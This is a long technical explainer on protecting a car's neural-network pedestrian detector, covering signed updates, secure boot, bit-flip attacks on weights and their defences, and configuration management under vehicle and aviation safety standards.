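In a *rollback* attack, someone reinstalls an old release with a known fault, such as release 7, which fails to detect children. Its signature is still valid, so an ECU also rejects any release with a lower number than the one installed. If release 8 turns out to be worse, the carmaker has to publish release 7's files again under a higher number.

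In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the car last month's genuine signed lists, so the car can't detect that a fix is available. Uptane's lists therefore expire, but the car can detect an expired list only if it has the current date. Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0* says that an ECU must receive a fairly recent time as soon as it has power. An expired list, like an expired certificate, should block new installations but not stop the detector that the car already runs.

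The smallest ECUs may do only *partial verification*, which relies on the director's list of files. An intruder with the director's keys could therefore install their own software on these ECUs. The computer that runs the detector should check both repositories, because it is powerful enough to do so.

After an update, each ECU signs a *version manifest*, a report of the software it now has. Uptane lets the ECU sign with a symmetric key, which is faster. But the director then needs online access to the same key, so an intruder in the director could forge the reports. The detector's computer should use its own private key, because an accident investigator may later rely on its reports.

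### New weights with old settings

A single signature over the detector's four files prevents anyone from mixing files within that folder, but in a real car, some of the settings may be on other ECUs. For example, the camera's processor might scale the image, and the brake controller might hold the confidence threshold above which it reacts to a pedestrian.

In this invented case, release 8 detects more pedestrians than release 7 but with lower confidence scores, so engineers lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35. If the brake controller misses its part of the update, the car runs the new weights with the old threshold. On the test set, that combination misses 7% of pedestrians, compared with 0.8% at the new threshold. Every file on every ECU has a valid signature, and nothing crashes. An attacker could cause this mismatch, and so could a flat battery halfway through the installation.

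In Uptane, a *bundle* is a set of files that one or more ECUs should install in the same update cycle. In Uptane's brake software example, the carmaker records which files for other ECUs the software depends on and which it conflicts with. For the detector, the carmaker would record that the release 8 weights need the release 8 camera settings and threshold. This record belongs in the list that staff sign offline, because otherwise an intruder at the director could order ECUs to install only part of a bundle.

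The carmaker should also have the vehicle check the combination of detector release and ECU settings every time it starts. Each ECU reports the digest of its settings, and the detector's computer compares the digests with the signed record for its release. This detects mismatched settings when a workshop has replaced a broken brake controller with one from stock.

### From power-on to a verified detector

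The download check doesn't cover what happens to the file in storage, so the car verifies it again at start-up. The program that does this must itself be genuine, and so must the operating system under it. *Secure boot* establishes this one stage at a time:

1. The chip starts from code that its manufacturer fixed in the silicon. This code compares the carmaker's public key with a digest burned into the chip, then uses the key to verify the first boot program.
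2. The first boot program sets up the memory and verifies the second.
3. The second boot program verifies the core of the operating system and its start-up settings.
4. The operating system opens the read-only storage area that holds the car's programs, and checks its contents against a signed root digest.
5. The perception program starts from that area and verifies the detector.

Each stage verifies the next before starting it. If an attacker replaces the operating system, the second boot program will not start the replacement.

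A *hardware security module* (HSM) supports this chain. In a car it is usually a small separate processor on the main chip, with its own protected memory. Other programs can use it to sign or decrypt data, but they can't read its private keys. An HSM can also store counters that only go up, which can record the lowest release number the car may run.

The detector usually sits outside the files that secure boot covers, because the carmaker updates it more often than the operating system. The carmaker can store the detector's digest among the verified programs, which ties the car to one detector but requires a new system image for every model update. Alternatively, it can store the release team's public key there and have the perception program check the detector's signature. That check alone would accept any detector the team has ever signed, including release 7, so the program must also compare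 the release number with the HSM's counter.

### How much checking fits into start-up

A driver may pull away within seconds of switching on the car. UN Regulation No. 152, which covers emergency braking in passenger cars, requires the car to notify the driver if the system still isn't ready after 15 seconds of driving above 10 km/h. A carmaker will want to be much faster, so suppose it allows two seconds to verify the model. The table uses assumed hashing speeds and adds a 4 GB model, which a more automated car might use to interpret the whole scene.

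| Hashing speed | 50 MB detector | 4 GB model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 MB/s, a slow HSM | 2 s | 160 s |
| 250 MB/s, an ordinary processor | 0.2 s | 16 s |
| 1,000 MB/s, a processor with hashing instructions | 0.05 s | 4 s |

Even the slow HSM can check the detector within the time budget, but only barely. For the 4 GB model, the main processor should hash the file and pass the 32-byte result to the HSM, which checks the signature in milliseconds. Even then, checking the whole file before use takes too long at every speed in the table.

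Linux can instead check storage in small blocks as programs read them. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page describes a Merkle tree over an entire storage area, usually with blocks of 4,096 bytes. With SHA-256, 128 digests fit into one block. The detector would fill 12,208 blocks, and its tree would need another 97, or just under 400 KB. When a program reads a block, the kernel checks it up to the root digest, and the read fails if anything doesn't match. The related fs-verity feature does the same for a single read-only file, according to kernel documentation hosted by AlmaLinux, so it suits a model stored separately. The perception program still has to compare the file's root digest with a signed one.

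Block-wise checking saves a lot of time for an operating system, since most of its files go unread at start-up. It saves much less for a neural network, because processing the first camera image uses nearly all the weights. Its main advantage for a model is that nobody can swap the file between the check and the load, which was possible on the KServe servers. As with the training images, several processor cores can share the hashing. Eight cores, each hashing 250 MB per second, would verify 4 GB in two seconds if the storage can deliver 2 GB per second.

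An option in dm-verity checks each block only on its first read. According to the documentation, this misses tampering that happens while the system is running. The option makes almost no difference for a detector that the program reads once per start and then keeps in memory, because dm-verity does not check the copy in memory with either setting.

The carmaker could also start the 4 GB model immediately and hash it in the background. Hashing it at 250 MB per second would take 16 seconds, during which a car moving at 50 km/h would travel about 220 metres while running an unverified model. It would be better to start with the 50 MB detector, which takes 0.2 seconds to verify, and switch to the large model once it passes verification.

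### Weights that change in memory

Computer memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, and radiation or an ageing cell can flip a bit. An attacker can also flip bits deliberately. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program accesses one row of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows, which may belong to another program.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) found eight bits they could flip in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card. They then arranged the memory so that a weight from another user's image classifier was stored on one of those bits, and tried up to 50 positions for each of five networks. In the worst case, ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, fell from 80.26% to 0.02%, and all five networks fell below 0.2%. On average, eight attempts were enough to remove 99% of a network's accuracy.

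Flipping one bit can have such a large effect because these networks stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, which have a five-bit exponent. Switching on the exponent's top bit multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.27 becomes about 17,700 and swamps everything else in its layer. Flips in the less significant bits had almost no effect on accuracy.

The detector's 8-bit weights are less vulnerable to bit flips. In the earlier conversion example, the computer stored 0.27 as 54 steps of 0.005. The worst single bit flip turns 54 into −74, so the weight becomes −0.37, which probably has little effect on a network with many layers. But the step size of 0.005 is often stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, and a single bit flip there can change it to about 1.7 × 10³⁶, which ruins the whole layer. The perception program should check that the few step sizes stay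 within a sensible range.

An attacker who can choose several bits to flip can still ruin an 8-bit network's accuracy. In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan reported that flipping 13 selected bits out of 93 million reduced a ResNet-18 classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while flipping 100 random bits reduced it by less than one percentage point.

The GPUHammer experiments were not done in a vehicle, and the attacker ran programs on the victim's graphics card with error correction switched off. The same attack produced no bit flips on two other NVIDIA cards, and vehicle computers mostly use a different type of memory. A carmaker can make such attacks much harder by keeping downloaded apps off the computer that runs the detector. The weights still need protection, because faults also occur at random without an attacker.

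*Error-correcting memory* (ECC) stores extra check bits. Researchers believe the A6000 uses one extra byte to protect every 16. This corrects one flipped bit in each 16-byte group and detects two, but three or more can go undetected or cause a wrong correction. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar measured a 3% to 10% slowdown on machine-learning tasks with ECC on, and concluded that it would stop their attack with reasonable overhead.

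A year later, that advice no longer held against a stronger attack. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards with ECC off. In 387 cases two flips fell within the same 16 bytes, and in two cases three did. With ECC on, the A6000 had an error about once an hour that it could detect but not correct. The card then stops every program and remains unusable until someone resets it, so in a car, such an attack would disable the detector instead of corrupting its weights. The programs may also use the wrong data for about 10 milliseconds before they stop.

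Periodic hashing covers errors that ECC misses. Once the detector is in memory, the perception program hashes its weights every ten seconds. At 250 MB per second, each pass takes 0.2 seconds, or 2% of one core's time. Hashing detects any number of flipped bits but can't correct them, and a car moving at 50 km/h may travel up to 139 metres with a changed weight before the next pass. The program has to hash the copy that the network uses. If the network runs on a graphics processor with separate memory, hashing the copy in main memory won't detect changes to the weights in use.

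A CRC would also detect random bit flips, and faster than a cryptographic hash. Neither detects faults in the arithmetic or in the intermediate results. The car can catch some of those faults by regularly running the model on a stored test image and comparing the output with the known correct one.

### What the regulations require

In the EU, the UK, Japan and many other countries, a carmaker needs official approval for each vehicle type before selling it, and two UN regulations extend this requirement to software. *UN Regulation No. 155* (UNECE, consolidated text, 2025) covers cybersecurity and lists forged updates and stolen signing keys among the threats that a manufacturer must address. UN Regulation No. 156 (R156) covers updates. According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the UK approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, R156 has applied in the EU since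 July 2022 to new vehicle types where the manufacturer's later updates affect approved characteristics, and since July 2024 to all new vehicle types.

For the detector, the main requirements of R156 are these:

- The carmaker protects the delivery of updates and ensures their integrity and authenticity, as Intecs Solutions (2021), an engineering company, summarises it.
- It records each update's purpose, the approved systems it may affect, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation. These items come from UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021).
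- If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle can restore the previous version, according to Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis.
- Anyone with the right equipment can read the software's identification from the vehicle.

That identification is normally an *RXSWIN*, a number that the carmaker assigns to all the software relevant to one regulation. The X stands for the regulation, so emergency braking has an R152SWIN. UL, a certification company, writes that the number should be unique for each software version. The original text of R156 is looser and requires a new number only if a software change leads to a new or extended approval, so two detectors could have the same RXSWIN.

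An RXSWIN is a label, like "pedestrians v7", so reading it from the car doesn't show which bytes are running. The carmaker's own register links the label to the bytes, and it must contain "integrity validation data" for the software. In the copy of the regulation in Glama's *un-r156.json*, this term can include checksums as well as hash values. A carmaker that records only a CRC may comply, but its register wouldn't expose a deliberately altered detector. The carmaker should record the SHA-256 digest and have the car report it too.

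The rules on RXSWINs are changing. A revised version of R156 became binding on 4 June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Amendements au Règlement de l'ONU n° 156* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) identifies it as the 01 series of amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working party received a proposal in May 2026 to add software identification to the emergency braking regulation and a dozen others. Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, would no longer require carmakers that declare software versions instead of using RXSWINs to update the declaration at every change. That would make it harder to tell from official records which detector a car should have.

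The Vehicle Certification Agency names ISO 24089 as the closest standard to R156. *Road vehicles — Software update engineering* (2023), as the standard is titled, sets out how companies should organise the engineering of updates. It states that it prescribes no specific technologies, so a carmaker can meet it without Uptane. ISO published a short amendment in July 2024. Both R156 and ISO 24089 are about updates, so rules on weights that change while the car is moving would have to come from elsewhere.

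### When verification fails

If the detector's file fails its check and the car doesn't run it, the car has no camera-based emergency braking and may hit a pedestrian it would otherwise have braked for. If the car runs the file anyway, it may brake hard on an empty motorway or fail to detect people at all. The digest doesn't help to choose between these risks, because one harmless flipped bit among 400 million causes the same mismatch as an attacker's backdoor. A rule against running any file that fails also lets a vandal disable emergency braking by damaging a single byte.

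The car can avoid this problem by storing two releases side by side, which takes only 100 MB, so that it nearly always has another verified detector to run. When release 8 arrives, the car writes it over the older of the two and keeps release 7 until release 8 has started successfully.

Keeping the previous release as a spare conflicts with rollback protection. If the HSM's counter moves to 8 as soon as the car installs release 8, release 7 can no longer run and the spare is useless. The carmaker should raise the counter only after release 8 has passed its self-test on the road, or when it withdraws release 7. Until then, somebody with workshop access could reinstall release 7.

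A withdrawn release may still be useful as a spare. Release 7, for example, misses children but still finds adults, so it may be better than no detector at all. The carmaker's safety engineers should decide beforehand whether each withdrawn release can be used this way, because the car can't work this out at start-up.

By default, dm-verity makes the read fail when a block doesn't match its digest. Engineers can instead have it log the problem and continue, restart the computer, halt it, or rebuild the block from stored correction data. Rebuilding is often possible, and according to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel checks the rebuilt block against its digest, so the car can safely use it. Restarting may help if the fault was temporary, but if the block is damaged, the computer will restart forever unless extra software prevents it. Logging and continuing would suit a test vehicle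 with an engineer on board, but not a customer's car.

For the detector, the carmaker might settle on these responses:

| What fails | What the car does |
| --- | --- |
| A new download | Discards it, keeps the current release and reports the failure |
| The stored file at start-up | Repairs it, or loads the other stored release |
| Settings from different releases | Returns every ECU to the last complete bundle |
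| The weights in memory while driving | Switches to a second verified copy in memory, then reloads the first |
| Every copy | Starts without the detector and warns the driver |

Starting the car without the detector is acceptable here because a human is driving, the brakes still work, and R152 requires a yellow warning light when emergency braking has failed. Radar may still let the car brake for other vehicles. A driverless taxi has no driver to warn, so it should not leave the depot if its detector fails at start-up. If the detector fails on the road, the taxi needs an independent system that can bring it to a safe stop.

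The carmaker can also cause such a failure, for example by signing a manifest with the wrong digest for one file. Every car that received the update would reject it at about the same time. If the carmaker sends each release to a thousand cars first and waits for their version manifests, it will find the mistake before the release reaches the other 999,000.

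## Configuration baselines under ISO 26262 and DO-178C

A car's computer can verify that its detector has the digest 9f2c...71e0, but only people can decide that customers' cars should run that file. Safety standards for cars and aircraft require an orderly way to make and record such decisions, called *configuration management*. It has four basic ideas:

- A *configuration item* is anything that a company identifies and controls as one unit, such as the training code or a test report.
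- A *baseline* is an approved set of configuration items, each in one exact version.
- *Change control* is the procedure for altering a baseline. Someone requests a change, others work out its effects, and a person with the necessary authority accepts or rejects it.
- *Problem reporting* records each fault or departure from the agreed process, and keeps it open until someone has resolved it.

UL Solutions' *Automotive SPICE Configuration Management SUP.8* suggests choosing the items by asking whether engineers need each one to build or describe the product. The carmaker needs the training code to build the detector and the labelling guideline to describe what the detector should find. The guideline defines whether a scooter rider counts as a pedestrian.

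A digest identifies an item but doesn't show whether anyone approved it. An experimental detector's digest is as exact as the released one's. NASA has required its software projects to specify who may authorise changes at each level of control. If only those people can use a particular signing key, a signature made with that key over the baseline's manifest can record their approval.

### What ISO 26262 asks

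Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers supporting processes, including configuration management, change management and confidence in software tools, according to ISO's public summary. The safety-certification company exida describes the objectives of configuration management in *Configuration Management ISO 26262*. The carmaker must be able to identify each work product and the conditions of its creation, reproduce them "in a controlled manner at any time", and trace the differences between versions. exida warns that the latest build environment may no longer support an older version of the software, so the environment needs version control too. Change management requires engineers to assess how a requested change could affect safety before making it.

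For each software tool, engineers consider whether a fault in it could introduce or hide an error in the product, and how likely they are to notice it. The answers give a *tool confidence level* (TCL) from 1 to 3. Only tools at TCL 2 or 3 need qualification, according to *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools*, a guide from the chipmaker Analog Devices. One of the four accepted qualification methods is to show that people have already used the tool for the same purpose under similar conditions.

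*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) predicts that several machine-learning tools will be classified as TCL 2 or 3, because other checks rarely expose their errors. The detector's converter might be an exception, since the comparison on a million images would probably reveal a fault. A labelling tool that draws every box ten pixels too far left is more dangerous, because if the carmaker uses it for both training and test images, the detector learns the error and the test counts it as correct. Model Engineering Solutions' *Tool Management for Compliance Functional Safety SOTIF AI and Cybersecurity Standards*, a consultancy's page, describes the same clause of part 8 as suitable for labelling tools.

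Part 6 of ISO 26262 distinguishes *configuration data*, which controls the build of a program, from *calibration data*, the parameter values that engineers apply after the build. Its annex on software configuration requires engineers to specify valid calibration values and to guard against unintended changes, for instance with plausibility checks, redundant copies or error-detecting codes. The detector's confidence threshold fits this description. The weights fit it only nominally, because no engineer can specify which values of a single weight are valid. The carmaker also needs a digest and a signature to protect against deliberate changes.

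### What DO-178C asks

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has five levels, from A, where a failure could have catastrophic effects on safety, to E, where a failure has none. StrictDoc's template *Software Configuration Management Plan* lists the activities that a plan should cover, including baselines, problem reports, change control, archiving, control of the development environment, and *load control*, which ensures that the right software goes into the right computer.

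DO-178C assigns each file or document to one of two control categories. Category 1 data needs the whole procedure, including baselines, problem reports and change review. Category 2 data mainly needs identification, protection against unauthorised changes, and safe storage. The executable program is in category 1, while test results are in category 2 because engineers rerun a test and file a new result instead of revising the old one.

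Problem reports also count as evidence about the process. Under *AC 20-115D*, the US aviation regulator (FAA) may ask a company that relies on its existing processes to show that it has closed every process-related problem report.

RTCA, the US publisher of DO-178C, sells the text. An unofficial bilingual copy of its seventh chapter, *软件配置管理流程 SOFTWARE CONFIGURATION MANAGEMENT PROCESS*, covers secure archiving and recovery of all configuration items, so that somebody can duplicate, regenerate, retest or modify the product years later.

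DO-178C also has a special class of data, the *parameter data item*, which changes how a program behaves without changing the program itself. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020), a non-binding paper by a user group of the standard's publishers, gives the example of a pressure sensor in an engine controller. Each sensor differs slightly, so the factory measures it and loads a correction table for that unit. Certification covers the table's structure and permitted ranges, and an approved manufacturing process covers the values. If a company instead fills in a parameter file before certification, any later change to the contents requires impact analysis, re-verification and re-certification.

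In a later paper on these files, the Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022) quotes the standard's two objectives for them. Engineers must show that each element has the correct value and, at levels A to C, that their verification covered every element.

A companion standard, DO-330, covers tool qualification. According to the toolmaker TASKING's *DO-330 Software tool qualification considerations*, qualification should make the risk that a tool error affects safety acceptably low. The Forum for Aeronautical Software says that a program that fills in a parameter file needs qualification if nobody verifies the contents afterwards, and so does a program that automates the verification. The program that fills in the file faces stricter requirements because it could put an error into the aircraft, whereas the verification program could only miss one.

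### Are weights code, parameter data or a tool's output?

Engineers wrote both standards for programs that people can read, and they disagree about how to classify trained weights.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, treat the trained model as the implementation of a software unit, the role code normally has. They estimated what share of ISO 26262's recommended methods would still apply, giving more weight to the most strongly recommended ones. If a component has a specification but nobody can read its implementation, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods, such as inspections and walkthroughs. If it is readable but has no specification, about half of each still apply. A pedestrian detector has both problems, since nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like.

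Aircraft software faces a further difficulty because DO-178C requires a check that the tests exercise all the code, and a neural network passes this check too easily. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) point out in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* that a single random input can run every line.

Dmitriev and colleagues reject classifying the weights as parameter data because engineers would have to verify all the behaviour that results from them. The classification seems natural, since the program stays the same when the weights change, but it would require the carmaker to show that each of the detector's 50 million weights has the correct value, and no single weight has a correct value to look up.

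A fourth proposal treats the trained model as a set of low-level requirements, the detailed design from which programmers write code. DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so developers don't have to trace weights to functions. The approach works because level D requires so little, and it is proposed only for that level.

*Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, combines two different networks with a monitor that suppresses the output when they disagree, so that the system can reach level C while each network only has to meet level D. The monitor requires the two networks' bounding boxes to overlap by at least 0.32, where 1 is a perfect match. The designers chose this lenient limit to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, so it is not evidence that the monitor catches enough errors.

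*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, an earlier study of the same classifier by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, treats the training data as the model's requirements. On that view, correcting a label means changing a requirement and completing the paperwork for that change.

If the weights are instead the output of a tool, engineers have to qualify the training program or verify what it produces. *Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai et al., 2023) proposes extending the qualification criteria to tools for training and data management. Qualifying a deep-learning framework and its graphics libraries would be an enormous job, and even a faultless training program would still learn from wrong labels. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA requires a qualified training environment only if the manufacturer claims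 credit for it, and prefers to focus on the fixed model that will fly. The FAA also wants evidence about the deployed model, and worries that the draft standard ED-324 overemphasizes the development process.

In that draft, SAE International and EUROCAE group one or more models with the data processing needed to run them and treat the group as one unit for assurance, so they do not have to classify a model as either code or data.

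The dispute affects verification far more than configuration management, because under any of these answers engineers have to identify the exact weights, control changes to them and archive them. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that traditional methods can meet DO-178C's configuration management objectives for machine-learning data at every level, though large datasets may need special care. In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues consider the weights at least as important as the code and want manufacturers to track requirements, data, software, training and test results together.

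### What it means to regenerate a model

For ordinary software, regenerating a release means compiling the archived source code with the archived compiler. The carmaker can do something similar with the detector if it starts from the 200 MB checkpoint, because repeating the conversion gives the same 50 MB file. If it starts from the images, it will usually get different weights. exida's phrase "reproduced in a controlled manner" could cover either approach, but they serve different purposes:

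| | Archive the exact weights | Archive everything needed to retrain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 250 MB for both models | More than 20 TB |
| Install the same detector in a replacement computer | Yes | Only if retraining gives identical bits |
| Repeat a test after an accident | Yes | Only if retraining gives identical bits |
| Correct faulty training data and train again | No | Yes |
| Main weakness after 15 years | Nobody can investigate how the fault arose | The graphics processors are obsolete, and some images may be gone |

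The carmaker needs to archive both the detector's weights and the means to retrain it. It needs the weights to reproduce a release, because retraining would produce a new detector that nobody had tested. If the released detector turned out to be faulty, the carmaker would struggle to correct it without the means to retrain.

### A baseline for the detector

The detector's baseline might contain these items, with invented, shortened digests that match the earlier records where the items are the same:

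| Item | Identifier | Who approves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data manifest, "pedestrians v7" | Merkle root e6a4...0b72 | Data manager |
| Label guideline, version 12 | SHA-256 3ec8...5d10 | Safety engineers |
| Lists for training and testing | SHA-256 70b9...e2f6 | Test laboratory |
| Training code | Git commit 7d03...e15a | Two reviewers |
| Container with the libraries | SHA-256 5a10...97be | Training team |
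| Pretrained network | SHA-256 33f9...c8d1 | Purchasing and safety engineers |
| Settings and random seeds | SHA-256 a47f...1c93 | Training team |
| Order of the examples | SHA-256 d27c...6f03 | Training team |
| Checkpoint | SHA-256 b81e...44c9 | Training team |
| Conversion record | SHA-256 58d2...ba07 | Second conversion team |
| 50 MB model | SHA-256 9f2c...71e0 | Release team |
| Labels, preprocessing and thresholds | SHA-256 of each file | Release team |
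| Test report | SHA-256 c3e0...946b | Test laboratory |

A manifest lists everything in the baseline, and the safety manager signs it as baseline 1. Dmitriev and colleagues used Git and DVC to manage the images for the runway sign classifier. A carmaker that did the same should add SHA-256 digests, since DVC relies on MD5.

### Correcting 3,000 labels

Suppose an engineer discovers that labellers marked wheelchair users as background in 3,000 images, because version 12 of the guideline didn't mention them. Each image shows one wheelchair user. Of the 3,000 images, 2,600 are for training and 400 for testing. She files a problem report, and the change goes through these steps:

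| Step | What digests can automate | What people have to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem report | Finding the cars that run the affected detector | Whether those cars are safe enough in the meantime |
| Impact analysis | Listing every item made from the old labels | Whether similar mistakes remain in the other images |
| Correction | Confirming that exactly 3,000 labels changed | Whether each new label is right |
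| Retraining | Linking the new checkpoint to the new data | Whether to start again or continue from the old weights |
| Re-testing | Confirming that the laboratory tested the new file | Which tests to repeat and which failures to accept |
| New baseline | Rejecting a manifest that lists an outdated item | Whether to approve the release |

The provenance records link the old Merkle root to the checkpoint, the converted model and the test report. The training code and container can stay as they are, but the guideline needs a version 13, or labellers will repeat the mistake next week. A second person can check all 3,000 corrections in about four hours, at five seconds each. If a comparison of the old and new Merkle trees shows 3,412 changed leaves instead of 3,000, the correction script has altered something it shouldn't have.

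Correcting the labels on the 400 test images lowers the released detector's score without any retraining. In the old test, it found 9,910 of 10,000 pedestrians, or 99.1%. The corrected labels add 400 wheelchair users, of whom it finds 300, or 75%. The old test had counted those 300 detections as false alarms. The overall score is now 10,210 out of 10,400, or 98.2%. The detector's file hasn't changed and its signature is still valid, but the carmaker can no longer rely on the old test report.

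The corrections affect fewer than one image in 13,000, yet retraining may change nearly all of the 50 million weights. The laboratory therefore has to repeat the full test, including the parts unrelated to wheelchairs. Suppose the new detector finds 10,320 of the 10,400 pedestrians, including 390 of the 400 wheelchair users, but misses 35 people whom the old one found. Some of those misses may not be due to the corrected labels, since retraining on the old labels would also have changed the results slightly. To find out, the carmaker could train three detectors on the old labels and three on the new ones, with different seeds. At the earlier estimate of $28,000 per run, that would cost about $170,000.

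If most of the 35 are children, the safety manager may reject the new detector even though its score is higher. Otherwise she signs baseline 2, and the carmaker sends out the update. Baseline 1 stays in the archive as long as any car runs the old detector.

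## What ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 and EASA ask about data

Baseline 1 identifies exactly which images the carmaker used, but it doesn't show whether they were well chosen. Several newer documents cover what the data should contain. ISO/PAS 8800 deals with AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 with self-driving vehicles. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, is drafting specifications for AI in aviation, based partly on DO-200B, an older standard for aeronautical databases, such as lists of runways and radio beacons.

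None of these texts is itself a binding law:

| Document | Standing | Latest text, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | First edition, December 2024; revision planned |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Third edition, March 2023 |
| EASA's Concept Paper on AI | Guidance | Issue 2, March 2024; Proposed Issue 03, June 2026 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal for new specifications | November 2025 |
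| DO-200B | Voluntary, but the FAA accepts it as a way to comply | 2015 |

### Four meanings of integrity

So far, integrity has meant that a file has not changed since a stated moment. Writers on datasets often use the word more broadly. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) first call dataset integrity fundamental to safety, which seems to mean quality in general. Later they say every image should be annotated "to ensure data integrity", which is about missing labels. They also list integrity as one of nine dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800, alongside correctness and completeness, so it must have a narrower meaning there.

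It helps to separate four questions:

- Unchanged bytes: is this the same file that the carmaker approved?
- Correct labels: does each box marked "pedestrian" contain one, and did the labellers miss anybody?
- Complete coverage: does the dataset include the conditions in which the car will drive, such as snow and unlit roads?
- Trustworthy origin: did the images come from the carmaker's own cameras, or from a supplier it has reason to trust?

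A dataset can do well on three of these and fail the fourth. For example, the carmaker's own fleet could supply 40 million daytime images with perfect labels and valid signatures, and the detector might still miss pedestrians at night.

### The dataset life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. It covers safety-related systems with AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds (ISO, 2024). The catalogue of the Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists the document as due for revision since 10 February 2026. It also lists two preliminary projects to revise the document in separate parts as abandoned, so the first edition is still the one to use.

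The document extends ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with systems that work as designed but not well enough. A detector that has never seen a wheelchair belongs to the second kind. The August 2024 draft from ISO divides work on a dataset into stages, shown here with the detector as the example:

1. Requirements: safety engineers decide that the dataset needs pedestrians at night.
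2. Design: they decide how many to record on real roads and how many to simulate.
3. Implementation: drivers record the images and contractors label them.
4. Verification: a team checks that the dataset meets the written requirements.
5. Validation: the team checks that the dataset suits its purpose, since the requirements may have left something out.
6. Maintenance: engineers update the dataset when, say, electric scooters become common.

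Safety analysis accompanies the first three stages. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm write that it is meant to find weaknesses in the dataset that could affect safety and to propose countermeasures. They describe four methods. In one, HAZOP, engineers apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset. For the detector, this might suggest no images of wheelchair users, fewer children than adults, or boxes in the wrong place. HAZOP would have had a fair chance of exposing the gap in version 12 of the labelling guideline, but only if one of the engineers had thought of wheelchairs. Another method, fault tree analysis, starts from an accident and works back to possible causes in the data.

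A program can easily check some dataset requirements. One example from Abbaspour and colleagues requires at least 10,000 images, all annotated, so a set of 11,000 images with 9,500 annotated fails. Another example allows pedestrians in the dataset to be at most 70% hidden. In one test case for this requirement, an annotator miscalculated the recorded value as exactly 70%. This case should also fail, but a program that checks only the number would pass it, and so would a check of the file's digest.

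The *independence* property requires that test data not repeat the training data. If the carmaker puts one frame of a video in the training set and the next frame in the test set, the detector can score well by recognising a scene from training. Comparing SHA-256 digests finds exact copies but not neighbouring frames, whose digests are unrelated. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study that used perceptual hashes to look for such near-copies in two driving datasets. An attacker can fool a perceptual hash, but that matters less when engineers are looking for their own mistakes. Training and test data can also overlap without looking alike. In nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two well-known datasets for learning road maps, the training and test sets often cover the same places, and scores fell significantly once researchers separated the data by location.

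The draft has a clause on confidence in development tools, but ISO's scope statement for the published edition excludes specific guidelines for software tools that use AI. Many companies now let a neural network suggest labels. The published edition offers no specific guidance to carmakers that do this, although a mistake by the network could affect millions of images.

### Safety-case prompts in UL 4600

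UL 4600 applies to vehicles that operate without human supervision (UL, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2023). It doesn't cover the emergency braking in the invented car, which has a driver, but it would cover a driverless taxi with the same detector. The third edition added autonomous lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

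UL 4600 requires a safety case and lists many *prompt elements*, which are topics the safety case should address. Some are mandatory, and others are recommendations that a manufacturer can leave out. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which used a voting draft, gives the example of a manufacturer that claims adequate perception. The manufacturer must support the claim with at least the rates of missed objects and false detections, but it chooses how to test them, and the standard sets no pass mark. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that whoever writes the safety case also has to define what "safe" means in it.

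UL lists data integrity and tool qualification among the topics. ai-vnv's *UL 4600*, an unofficial summary, takes data integrity to include the quality of training data, the accuracy of labels and the management of datasets. If that is right, digests alone would answer only a small part of the topic. For the taxi, the carmaker could address data and suppliers with claims like these:

- Provenance: every recording in "pedestrians v7" came from a known vehicle or a supplier under contract. Signed delivery records support this claim.
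- Data integrity: the training cluster read the same images and labels that the data manager approved. The Merkle root and the training record support this claim, but say nothing about whether the labels are right.
- Tool faults: the labelling tool places boxes correctly. The carmaker can support this by drawing boxes by hand on a sample of images and comparing them.
- Supply-chain faults: the pretrained network is the one the supplier tested, and it has no known backdoor. A signature supports the first half, and security tests give limited support to the second.

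This freedom suits a field where methods change quickly, but it also lets a manufacturer write a weak argument. For example, a safety case could cite DVC's MD5 digests as evidence that a supplier hasn't swapped a file. An assessor should reject that argument, but to do so she must already know that MD5 is weak.

### How DO-200B treats aeronautical data

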